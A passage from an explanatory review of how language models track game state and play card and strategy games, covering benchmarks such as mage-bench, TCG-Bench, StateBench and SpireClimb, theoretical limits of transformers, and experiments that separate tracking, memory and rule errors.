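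Ramesh and colleagues also had a judge model compare some of the notes with the engine's record. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 overall and o4-mini's scored 0.25, the same order as the points they lost. The judge was o4-mini itself, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the ranking. Both models scored lowest on carrying information over from earlier turns, which includes noticing that cards shift position in the hand when someone plays or discards one.

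### Newer models outside card games

All the models in the Hanabi and General Game Playing studies are at least a year old. The Hearthstone Battlegrounds tasks cover newer models, but only with single questions. Most longer tests of models from 2026 are outside card games.

One of these, *EnvSimBench* (2026), asks models to simulate how an environment responds to an action. Seven models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned before answering and gave the correct state 99–100% of the time when the action changed nothing, but 19–25% of the time when it changed something. Their overall scores were between 39% and 43.5%, which implies that about a quarter of the actions changed nothing. Overall scores on such a test depend heavily on that share, and the same models would have scored around 60% if half of the actions had changed nothing.

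*PetriBench* (2026) reports much better results on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules, a little like cards moving between zones. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort gave exactly the right answer 98% of the time at the easiest level and 86% at the hardest. Claude Opus 5 scored 96% and 72%. Guesswork can't explain these scores, since the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 got 12% on the easiest level and none right on the hardest. More reasoning raised the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna's score on the easiest level from 11% at medium effort to 65% at the highest.

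Models still have difficulty with long sequences of changes. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can work out the complete final state of a small artificial world from its starting state and a list of events. GPT-5.6 Sol got 95% right after one event and 13% after 64. If each event had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, the model would get only about 4% right after 64 events (0.95^64). The actual score is probably higher partly because it averages over easy and hard cases, as in the General Game Playing study. Over sequences of 8 to 64 events, the model got 79 of 96 states right in its best family of tasks and 17 of 96 in its worst.

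An early error does not always make the final state wrong. When *Grid-Bench* asked separately about different points in the same sequence, every model sometimes gave a wrong state for an earlier point and a correct one for a later point. The models worked out each answer from scratch, so they didn't have to build on their previous mistakes. A player who updates the same written record every turn has to build on any mistakes already in it.

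*When Context Changes* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that supplying the current state helps. It uses long logs of operations that move items between slots and asks which item is in a given slot at the end. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly from the full log and all 40 from a snapshot of the final contents. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 of 40 correctly from the log, with nine answers cut off before they were complete, and all 40 from the snapshot. Every wrong answer named an item that had been in the slot earlier.

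## Why do these errors arise?

A model that leaves exiled cards out of the deck may have lost track of them, recalled a different version of the discover rule, mixed up the order of the effects or missed a line in a long transcript. The game log looks the same in all four cases. Experiments that change one thing at a time can sometimes distinguish the causes, though most use chess or artificial tasks rather than Magic.

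### Reconstructing the board from a transcript

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which can draw on all earlier tokens. Since the text is the model's only record of the game, the model must work out where a card is from the events described there.

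*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) formalizes this task. Given a starting state *x* and actions *δ*₁ to *δ*ₙ, the model must find (*δ*ₙ ∘ … ∘ *δ*₁)(*x*), the state that results from applying the actions in order. Often the model can look up the answer instead. If the last line about Galvanic Giant puts it in the graveyard, the model only has to find that line. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers do as well as they do because rereading the input often turns state tracking into retrieval. Retrieval fails when a line gives a change without its result. For example, "Put the top card on the bottom" doesn't identify a card unless the reader already knows the order of the deck.

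There is a theoretical limit on how much of this work a transformer can do in a single pass, without writing anything down first. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, illustrate it with five balls and a list of swaps, such as "swap 1 and 3, swap 3 and 5". No transformer with a fixed number of layers can work out where every ball ends up for arbitrarily long lists. They proved that tracking chess positions is at least as hard, because a player can set up five pieces so that fixed sequences of moves rearrange them exactly as the swaps rearrange the balls.

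The result assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The chess version applies when the record gives only the starting and finishing squares of each move. Standard notation also names the piece, and may be easier to follow. The limit concerns lists of unlimited length, and a network with more layers can handle longer lists, so the theorem does not rule out a current model following the twelve card movements in the Walk with the Ancestors example.

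Written reasoning relaxes the limit because each step the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next. A model can write down the positions of all five balls after each swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) calculates how much writing is needed. The model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but if it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any system with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

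These proofs show that suitable settings exist for an idealised transformer, but not that training would find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to solve such swap problems through written steps. This is still far from showing that a general-purpose model learns to do so from ordinary text.

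### Experiments on tracking

Older models lost track of a changing state very quickly. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) told models the order of three people in a line, listed up to ten swaps and asked which of two people stood further to the right. GPT-3.5 was right 95% of the time before any swaps and 54% after one, when guessing would give about 50%. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B scored 52% without written reasoning and 84% with it. GPT-4o scored 100% without written reasoning, but tracking three people is easier than tracking five balls, and ten swaps is a short list.

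*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested much newer models on much longer lists. Its benchmark, StateBench, sorts updates into four kinds. The table adds a Magic counterpart for each.

| Kind of update | In code | In a game of Magic | Four models of autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | Each player starts at 20 life | Strong |
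| Replaced by a stated value | x = 4, later x = 2 | The Giant is now in the graveyard | Strong |
| Changed relative to itself | x = x + 5 | The player loses 3 life | Falls to chance on long inputs |
| Copied or swapped | x = y | The players exchange life totals | Falls to chance on long inputs |

The models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Their accuracy on the two harder kinds fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Judging by the benchmark's typical prompts, 10,000 tokens is about 400 to 700 updates, and even 400 would take about 33 plays of Walk with the Ancestors and the Giant.

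The four versions of each problem have the same number of variables and updates, with the updates in the same places. The researchers made an easier version from the swap version by writing out the value that each swap would have copied. Length alone can't explain the failures, because the models did well on long lists that stated every result. The same should apply to game logs, since a model has to calculate the new total from "loses 3 life" but can read it directly from "life total: 14".

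The researchers also trained small networks (275 million parameters) from scratch on these problems. Networks built on Gated DeltaNet, which update an internal memory with each token, learned the first three kinds from lists of up to 256 updates and then handled lists of 64,000 perfectly. Transformers of the same size got worse on longer lists and never fully learned swaps, even at the lengths they had trained on. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, found a similar difference when they wrote the swaps as computer code that printed some values along the way. These experiments changed only the network's design and kept the data the same, so they are good tests of whether design causes the difference. But the small transformers in StateBench answered without written reasoning, which commercial models can use.

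The single-pass limit doesn't explain every failure. The same paper proves that an idealised transformer with enough numerical precision can keep running totals of any length, yet the commercial models lost track of them. Wording also matters, since open models with 7 billion parameters handled long lists better when the updates concerned "magic numbers" hidden in a text than when the same updates concerned spreadsheet cells.

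Transformers can also learn to track a game from its moves. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers only on lists of chess moves. With enough data, the models located pieces and predicted legal moves with high accuracy, but they needed access to the whole game history.

A model may do well in ordinary games without reliably tracking the board. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes earlier work on transformers trained to play the board game Othello. One transformer, trained on championship games, predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced a few of its moves with other legal ones, it made illegal moves in most games. Magic players constantly meet unfamiliar positions, so a model that relies on common sequences of moves could fail in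 the same way.

*ChessArena* helps to separate tracking from knowledge of the rules. When DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking could see the board, they identified pieces and listed their legal moves almost perfectly. Most models played best when they could see the board and reason about it. In blindfold games they had only the moves, but four models, including Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, still played competently. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) notes that chess is well suited to isolating memory and updating because it has a fixed start, no chance and no hidden moves. In Magic, random draws and the opponent's hidden hand add uncertainty that even perfect tracking cannot remove.

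### Remembered cards and rules

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Magic, and some of what they retain is wrong. A model may recall the wrong cost for a card, confuse two cards or apply a familiar rule to a game that uses a different one. For example, it could misinterpret an instruction in *Slay the Spire*, a single-player deck-building video game, to shuffle a card into the draw pile. The instruction means placing the card at a random position, but similar wording in Hearthstone can suggest shuffling the whole deck.

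The evidence from Magic is anecdotal. One reader of mage-bench's game logs reported that the models' reasoning often gave cards the wrong cost or effect. The project's developer, GregorStocks, replied in the February 2026 discussion *I taught LLMs to play Magic* that recent changes to the harness should have made these errors less common, but that the errors still happened, especially with cheaper models. Neither gave figures.

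These errors have two possible explanations. The first is that the model lacks information, because the harness lets it look up a card's text but it doesn't use the tool and has to rely on memory. Supplying the text should fix this. The second is interference, where the model has the correct text in its context but follows its memory anyway. The logs as described aren't enough to distinguish between the two.

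The best sign of interference comes from outside Magic, in the trading game where models applied a rule missing from the written rules. But familiarity usually helps. When Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in their games with numbered labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match rate fell by 9 points after one move and by 18 after ten.

Models can also break a written rule in a game they have never seen. Hexfolk, the strategy game in *Legal Is Not Good*, forbids players to train a unit in an occupied city. After the researchers added this rule to the prompt, attempts to break it still made up 75% of the illegal moves of a small Llama model and 43% of those of a small Ministral model. Hexfolk was new, so the models cannot have been recalling its rules, though habits from similar games may have contributed to the errors.

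### Effects that interact

Some errors occur without a long history or a false memory. *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs* tested whether models understand how two cards from *Slay the Spire* affect each other. The researchers paired each of 75 cards with every card in the set, including itself, in both orders, which gave 5,625 pairs. For each pair, a model had to judge whether playing the first card and then the second does more good than the two effects separately (a positive synergy), more harm (a negative synergy) or neither.

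Suppose one card gives the player 5 Block, which absorbs damage, and another deals damage equal to the player's Block. The two cards have a positive synergy when played in that order. A card that prevents damage has a negative synergy with one whose energy requirement drops each time the player loses health.

The prompt explained the game and its keywords, and included eight worked examples. It left out the card names so that the models would not rely on what they remembered about the cards. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision *P* (the share of the model's answers of one kind that were right) and recall *R* (the share of pairs of that kind that it found) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

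| Model | Accuracy | F1, positive (947 pairs) | F1, none (4,553 pairs) | F1, negative (125 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with extra training | 79% | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76% | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42% | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o scored 81%, the same as a program that always answered "none" would. It found 71% of the positive synergies, all of which such a program would miss, but only 31% of the negative ones. Only 11% of the pairs it called negative were actually negative, which means about 39 correct answers and more than 300 wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores leave out the 15% of its answers that didn't follow the required format.

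The researchers read GPT-4o's answers and sorted the mistakes into types, without counting them. Several types involved timing. The model might let a card boost damage that had already been dealt, insert the second card before the first had finished, or leave out an effect that was still active. It also rejected real synergies because they took more than one turn to produce a benefit.

Other mistakes involved the rules or the game situation. Weak reduces an enemy's attack damage by 25%, and a second use only makes the effect last longer, but in one answer GPT-4o wrote that two uses would reduce the damage by 50%. It also invented unusually good or bad situations and attributed the result to the cards. When two cards had similar effects, it often mistook a larger total for a synergy.

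When the prompt required the model to copy out both card texts word for word, it altered their meaning less often. Adding a separate step for the order of events reduced timing errors, but reminders of important rules made no significant difference. A model can therefore have the right text, repeat it correctly and still misapply it, so forgetting the card does not explain such errors.

The study is better evidence that this cause exists than of how much it matters in play. Some pairs have both good and bad effects, so their labels depend partly on judgement, and with only 125 negative pairs, a few doubtful labels could affect the score. The researchers note that real play corrects some timing and rule errors because the game shows the actual result after every move. All five models are now old, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5's results on Hearthstone Battlegrounds suggest that the best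 current models handle many card effects correctly.

### Long transcripts and many tools

A model can overlook more lines in a longer transcript and make more kinds of mistakes with more tools. GregorStocks describes a trade-off between giving mage-bench's players all the information they need and overwhelming them at high cost. He wrote that more powerful tools might help, but that "most current models have problems with large MCP toolsets" (MCP is a common standard for connecting models to tools).

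*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of failure ended a game. On each turn, a model could ask for the board, ask for the legal moves or make a move. It lost the game if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action or went ten exchanges without moving. Against an opponent that moved at random, 15 reasoning models lost 24% of their games this way and 29 other models lost 72%. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60%, while o3 at medium effort lost none.

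These losses can't come from a long transcript, because the harness started a new conversation every turn and left out the earlier moves. Claude Fable 5's tool error in MTG Bench also came on turn 1, so tool errors seem to be a separate problem from length. The evidence that length alone causes errors is weaker, since recent models did well in StateBench at finding the latest value in long lists of stated values. A real game log is less orderly than those lists, so a model may still miss details in it.

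### Interventions that separate the causes

Restating the board every turn removes the need to track it but leaves the rules and card effects as hard as before, so if errors mostly disappear, tracking was the main problem. Kolasani and colleagues tried this in chess, along with several other changes. The scores below are the percentage of games won against a random opponent, with draws counting as half a win, over 30 games per setting.

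| What the model gets | Grok 3 Mini (low effort) | o4-mini (low effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always shown | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always shown | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both always shown | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board on request, no legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Board and legal moves on request, plus past moves | 75.0 | 76.7 |

In the first setting, both models could already ask for the board and the legal moves. When o4-mini received both automatically, its score rose by 23 points, probably because it had fewer tool calls to make rather than because it had new information. Without the list of legal moves, o4-mini did no worse but Grok 3 Mini's score fell by 25 points, so the two models seem to have different weaknesses. With 30 games per setting, a difference of 10 points could easily be luck, and so could Grok 3 Mini's improvement when it received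 the board and the legal moves automatically.

The previous section's comparison between a full log and a snapshot of the final contents shows a much larger benefit from restating the state. But a snapshot is also far shorter than a log, so the comparison can't separate the effect of restating the state from the effect of shortening the input. StateBench avoids this because all four versions of each problem have the same number of updates in the same positions.

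By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that models trained to play chess from the current position performed about as well as models trained from the full list of moves. But the comparison measured how well the models played after training, not how accurately they represented the board, and a weak player may choose equally poor moves with or without a clear view of the position.

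The effect of reasoning is weaker evidence about the cause. In *ChessArena*, nearly all models played badly when they had to answer without reasoning. That fits the state-tracking explanation, but reasoning also lets a model reread a card, work through the timing or check a tool's instructions, so better play with reasoning is compatible with every explanation.

Supplying card texts and renaming cards are more useful in combination. A test could present the same Magic position in three ways: with the real names and texts, with invented names and the real texts, and with the real names but one altered cost or effect. If a model kept using the original cost in the third version, it would be relying on memory instead of the supplied text. If it made the same mistakes in all three, the errors would have another cause. *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs* comes closest to the second version. Errors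 persisted without the names, though a model might still recognise a well-known card from its wording.

Interference from remembered cards remains a conjecture in Magic until someone runs the third version. Controlled experiments on artificial tasks support the idea that tracking failures cause errors, and chess offers weaker evidence. In the card-pair study, older models misjudged interactions even when given the card texts. The share of Magic errors due to each cause is unknown and probably differs between models, as it seems to for Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini in chess.

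## Do models play well once software enforces the rules?

Even when a rules engine runs the game, a model can misread a card or make a legal but poor choice. Most models from 2025 and early 2026 played badly with an engine's help, but results on one card game improved sharply during 2026.

### Magic with the rules enforced

In *mage-bench*, models play full games of Magic against each other through XMage, which enforces the rules for more than 28,000 different cards, according to GregorStocks's README for the project. Each model gets the same information a human player would, so it can't see its opponent's hand.

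A model plays mainly through two tools. It calls the first to wait until it has a decision to make, and the tool returns a list of choices. When the model is choosing a card to play, the list contains only cards it can cast with the mana available. The model then calls the second tool to pick a card, name its attackers or assign its blockers.

GregorStocks deliberately leaves strategy advice out of the prompt, so models have to work out for themselves that they should play lands. But the prompt GregorStocks posted in February 2026 could still affect how well they played. It included an instruction that models with playable cards "should play them before passing". This is often bad advice in Magic, because some cards work best on the opponent's turn. Many blue decks, for example, rely on counterspells, which cancel a spell the opponent has just cast. The next line softened the instruction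 by letting a model pass if it chose to play nothing more. Each model also received a personality. The "grudge-holder" had to target whoever had hurt it last, which will sometimes be the wrong target.

In the same discussion, danielvinson, a former competitive player, reviewed a few games in Legacy, a format that allows most of the cards ever printed. The play was so poor that danielvinson doubted the results were valid. The models didn't seem to grasp which player should attack and which should defend. They also never took a mulligan, which means trading a bad opening hand for a new one with one fewer card. danielvinson estimated that at least one player does this in about 75% of Legacy games. XMage offers the mulligan as a legal choice and the prompt explained how to take it, so never taking one was a failure of judgement rather than of rules knowledge.

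GregorStocks agreed that the standard was "nowhere near high enough" to show which deck was best. The project's page, written no later than 10 April 2026, says that "even frontier models play pretty bad Magic". That judgement applies to models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and every other model released since that spring.

### What the Magic ratings measure

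According to mage-bench's *Scoring*, models start each season with an Elo rating of 1600, and every two-player game changes the ratings of both players. Elo first predicts the result. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The player's rating then changes by 32 × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *E* is 0.5 when the players have equal ratings, so the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Each two-player format has its own ratings, and a combined rating covers all of them. Games of Commander, a four-player format, don't count towards any rating.

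By 1 June 2026, the second season had reached 214 games between 36 models. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1747 points, followed by GPT-5.2 (1737), GPT-5.3 Codex (1728), Gemini 3 Pro (1722) and DeepSeek V3.2 (1696), according to GregorStocks's *LLM Benchmark Results*. The first four are too close to rank. The 25-point lead of first over fourth gives the leader an expected score of 54% between them, and a single win between equal players is worth 16 points. Each model had played at most 12 rated games on average. Gemini 3 Pro had won the first season by beating Claude Opus 4.6 two games to one, which is also too few games to tell which player is better in a game with so much luck.

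More games would make the ranking more reliable but would not show whether the top model plays well, because one model can rank first even if they all play badly. Testing the models against a fixed opponent would help show this. XMage comes with a conventional computer player, which GregorStocks wrote does "a fine job with straightforward decks". In the same February discussion, GregorStocks told a user who wanted to test a deck that language models would be slower than this program and probably give worse results.

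### A new card game with adjustable opponents

In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) invented a two-player card game called TCG-Bench and tested 17 models on it against opponents of known strength. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. Champions stay on the table and attack, Spells have a single effect, and Tricks trigger under certain conditions, such as an attack. The 30 cards used in the test are private, so models can't have learned about them in training. On each turn, a model receives the game state and the available moves. The game is much smaller than Magic, with an average of about 3.5 legal moves per turn and 11 turns per game.

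The opponent chooses its moves by *rollouts*, games played to the end with random moves. For each legal move *m*, it plays *k* of these games and calculates

score(*m*) = (1/*k*) × (outcome₁ + … + outcome*ₖ*)

The opponent then picks the move that won most often. This choice depends heavily on luck with one rollout per move, but 1,000 rollouts estimate each move's success rate to within about three percentage points. Even with 1,000, the opponent is a simple player. It has no access to the model's hand, so it simulates games against a copy of its own, and it assumes that everyone plays at random after the move being tested.

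The table shows the average win rate and the results of some individual models, all playing in English. A dash means Alrashed and colleagues list no result.

| Rollouts per move | Average | Grok 3 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 53.4% | 46.0% | 52.4% | 45.0% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 18.2% | 36.6% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 15.4% |
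| 5 | 13.1% | 10.2% | 17.2% | 11.0% | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 10.7% | – | 15.0% | – | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.2% | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | – | – | – | – | – |

Since the engine tracked the board and listed the legal moves, these losses mostly reflect weak choices. Alrashed and colleagues read some of the games and found that models often built an early lead and then missed a chance to win immediately. They also cite the 60% of losses that came on turn 10 or later as a sign of poor long-term planning, but this is weaker evidence because the average game lasted more than 11 turns.

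Larger models did not reliably play better. Qwen3-32B won more often than Qwen3-235B, which has about seven times as many parameters, at every level where both have results. Reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash against the weakest opponent but hurt it against stronger ones. Alrashed and colleagues suggest that reasoning produces strategies that skilled players can exploit. The cause remains unclear, though, because the rollout opponent always simulates random play and doesn't adapt to anyone's strategy.

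The averages call for some caution because they don't always cover the same models. The full results list ten English entries against the one-rollout opponent but only four against the ten-rollout opponent. Some figures also conflict. The paper's text gives Qwen3-32B a win rate of 21.5% in English and 11.2% in Arabic against the five-rollout opponent, and describes the difference as a major finding, but the full results give 17.5% for both languages.

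All the models in the full results date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small or inexpensive. None is a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the 2.5% figure does not measure what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Random moves in place of invalid answers

TCG-Bench requires a model to put its move between two markers. If the program can't find a legal move there, it plays a random legal one. Qwen3-32B followed the format 89% of the time in English, so random moves replaced about one in nine of its answers. A model's win rate therefore combines its own play with random play, in proportions that differ between models.

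Alrashed and colleagues also tried a more lenient parsing method, which searches the whole answer for the last legal move mentioned and tolerates small spelling differences. Qwen3-235B's win rate against two rollouts rose from 15% to about 33%, and the smaller Qwen3-30B's win rate against ten rollouts rose from 8% to about 15%. The starting figures come from the paper's full results. Its text gives about 20% and 5% instead, but the gains are large with either set. The higher figures may also be inexact, because lenient parsing could credit a model with a move it mentioned only to reject.

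In hexfolk, the strategy game in *Legal Is Not Good*, an invalid answer ends the player's turn, so a model that never produced a valid move would do nothing for the whole game. In TCG-Bench, such a model would score the same as a random player.

### Were the models worse than random?

Alrashed and colleagues conclude that current models play TCG-Bench worse than a random player. They plot a random baseline on a chart without giving numbers for it, and some of their other results seem to conflict with the claim. Two random players would each win half their games if they went first equally often. A random player should win slightly less than half against the one-rollout opponent, which tries out every move once. Yet Grok 3 Mini and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash both won just over half their games against that opponent, so they seem to play it at least as well as a random player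 would, unless they always went first and going first is an advantage.

Lenient parsing also raised the Qwen models' win rate, which is evidence against the claim. It replaces random moves with moves from the model's answer, so it should have lowered the win rate if the models' choices were worse than random.

Qwen3-235B, with lenient parsing, also played an opponent that used Monte Carlo tree search, which spends its rollouts on moves that look promising so far. The model won about 66% of its games when the opponent had two rollouts per decision. Two rollouts are too few to try each of 3.5 moves even once, so the opponent was probably playing almost at random. Alrashed and colleagues describe it as weaker than the simple rollout player but don't compare it with a random one.

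Their claim may still hold for the weaker models, or for stronger models against better opponents. Llama 3.1 8B won only 29% of its games against the one-rollout opponent.

### Training on the game

Alrashed and colleagues kept their cards private because they suspected that models do well at famous games partly from having seen them in training. To test this, they trained SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 examples from games played by a rollout-based expert, mixed with 8,000 examples of ordinary text tasks. SmolLM3 itself had written a commentary on each of the expert's moves. After 600 training steps, the model's win rate against the five-rollout opponent rose from 16% to 30%.

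At that level, the trained model did better than every larger model in the full results, the best of which won 17.5% of its games. So a modest amount of practice data can matter more than model size. The training may also have taught the model to format its answers correctly, which would raise its score without improving its strategy.

Oddly, a 3-billion-parameter model won 16% of its games before any of this training, about as often as the best of the larger models. If it often failed to follow the format, most of its moves would have been random, and 16% would be close to the random player's win rate. That would support the claim that larger models play no better than random against this opponent, whereas lenient parsing suggests they do better. Knowing the random player's win rate would settle the question.

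The result also makes mage-bench's findings more surprising. Language models still played Magic badly in early 2026, although their training included far more text about Magic than SmolLM3's did about TCG-Bench. A possible reason is that text about Magic mostly explains cards and strategy, whereas SmolLM3's training examples showed what a good player chose in particular positions.

### When a legal player loses to a random one

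Models can play worse than random, and *Legal Is Not Good* gives full figures for one such case. Its author, Federico Lucca, designed the game hexfolk in November 2026 and pre-registered his questions and expected answers in writing before the test games. The game has no cards and no hidden information. Two players on an island of hexagonal tiles collect stars from their cities and spend them on units and technology. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or having the higher score after 30 rounds.

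Lucca compared models with simple programs, including a random player and a "rule" player that follows a priority list a few lines long. In the results below, each figure for a language model or decision model comes from 50 games, and each figure for a program comes from 200.

| Player | Games won against random | Games won against the rule player |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | 0% | 0% |
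| Llama 3.1 8B, picks from a list | 10% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B, free text | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B, picks from a list | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini Decision | 80% | 0% |
| Nimble | 100% | 40% |
| Program that looks one move ahead | 97% | 30% |
| Program that searches by rollouts | 100% | 95% |

When the two small language models answered in free text, almost all of their answers were invalid, so they hardly took part in the game. When they picked from a numbered list of legal actions instead, Llama lost 37 of its 50 games against the random player and drew eight, and Ministral lost 47. Lucca had predicted that the list would be enough for them to beat the random player.

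One reason is that they ended their turns too early. "End turn" is always a legal action, and the two models took an average of 0.9 and 0.4 other actions before choosing it, leaving units at home and stars unspent. The random player took an average of 2.8 because it often picked something else from the list. Ending turns early can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 7B, which Lucca ran on his own computer, took almost as many actions as the random player and still won only 30% of its games. The random player won 40%, and the rest were drawn.

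The order of the list also affected the models' choices. A local copy of Llama picked the first option 66% of the time, compared with 27% if its choices had been evenly spread. Lucca then shuffled the list at every decision, which removed any advantage or disadvantage of a fixed order, but Llama still favoured whichever option came first. Its win rate against the random player rose from 4% to 18%, a difference small enough to be luck.

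Magic also allows passive play, since a player can nearly always pass. The mage-bench prompt's instruction to play cards before passing may have prevented some of this, but it may also have encouraged models to play cards too soon.

The last four rows of the table show how much the choice of player matters once every move is legal. Gemini Decision and Nimble are *decision models*, which assign a probability to each option instead of writing text. Nimble beat the random player in all 50 games and nearly matched the rule player. A search program that uses no language model and takes about 0.06 seconds per move did much better.

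### Gin rummy and poker

GameLab's *Can frontier AI models actually play Gin Rummy?* tested five stronger models, all from early 2026. In gin rummy, players collect sets and runs of cards and try to reduce their *deadwood*, the value of the cards left over. A player can end the hand by "knocking" with 10 points of deadwood or less, or wait for zero ("gin"), which earns a bonus. Every turn, the models received their hand, their deadwood total and the available actions, and had up to three attempts to answer. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats in between, which removes some of the luck.

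All five models tried at least once to discard a card they had just taken from the discard pile, which the prompt forbade. The software rejected these attempts. GameLab does not report how often they happened.

| Model | Games won, of 80 | Share of wins by knocking | Share of wins by gin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 86% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 88% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 53% | 44% |

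The figures, from GameLab's *Leaderboards*, show a real difference in skill between the models, since 69 wins in 80 games are very unlikely to be luck. They also suggest a difference in style, with GPT-5.2 more often holding out for gin, which gives the opponent extra turns to finish first. But one of the other two models, Grok 4.1, was a version without reasoning. If these two models also played 80 games each, they won only 28 of 160 between them, so the leaders' win rates are partly due to weak opposition. GameLab had not yet tested the models against people.

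The poker results have the same limitation. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) had six models play 15,000 hands of Texas Hold'em in two-player matches in January. GPT-5.2 did best, winning an average of 143 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand, and winning more than one per hand is a sign of very weak opponents. Players also ran out of chips and bought more 368 times, or about once every 41 hands, which suggests they took large risks. The other models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large, so the field included both leading models and cheaper ones.

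The following month, Google DeepMind and Kaggle announced a poker tournament between models (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Such a tournament can rank models but, like mage-bench's ratings, has no fixed standard of good play. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* provides one by having every agent play against the company's own poker program, and it adjusts the results for luck.

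### Slay the Spire

Single-player games avoid the problem of weak opponents, because every model faces the same challenge. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports results from SpireClimb, a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI that covers the deck-building game Slay the Spire and its sequel. By November 2026, frontier models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, whereas months earlier they could barely win at all.

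This is the best evidence that the poor results from early 2026 are out of date. Slay the Spire requires many of the same judgements as Magic, such as which cards to add to a deck, when to attack and when to defend. But it has no opposing player with a hidden hand, so the improvement may not fully carry over to Magic.

Language models still have a lot of room to improve at the hardest setting. *Amber Eye*, a specialised program rather than a language model, won 90 of 100 games at the top difficulty level with one of the game's characters, according to its developer, 8e9f. It learned by playing about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer, and it examines up to 262,000 positions before each move. The two results may not use identical settings, but that probably doesn't explain the gap between the language models' 20% and Amber Eye's 90%. The language models' progress is still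 impressive because they reached their level without that kind of dedicated training.

### A Balatro bot with Python tools

Balatro is a single-player video game in which players form poker hands to reach a target score. They also collect Jokers, cards that change how hands score. In September 2026, a bot that uses GPT-6 Astra beat what many players consider the game's hardest combination, the Black Deck at Gold Stake. The deck allows one extra Joker but one fewer hand per round, and Gold Stake adds the penalties of every lower difficulty level. The bot's maker, Jacopo Attolini, first said it could "reliably" beat Balatro, then changed this to "repeatedly", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake*.

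The bot's success depends on three pieces of software. Balatro deals the cards, enforces the rules and calculates the actual score. Python tools handle numerical work, which helps because a few Jokers can multiply one another's effects and make a hand's score hard to estimate. GPT-6 Astra makes the choices that depend on judgement, such as which Jokers to buy and when to save money. The bot also needs a link to the game. In BalatroBench, a separate project, a Python framework called BalatroBot reads the game state and carries out the model's actions.

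The wins show that a leading model with calculation tools can beat a very demanding game. They don't show how often it wins, since a bot that won three games in 100 would also have beaten Balatro repeatedly. They also don't show how much of the success is due to the model rather than the tools. Testing a weaker model or a simple scripted player with the same tools would help separate the two. If it won about as often, the tools would account for most of the success.

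## Do models improve with practice or training?

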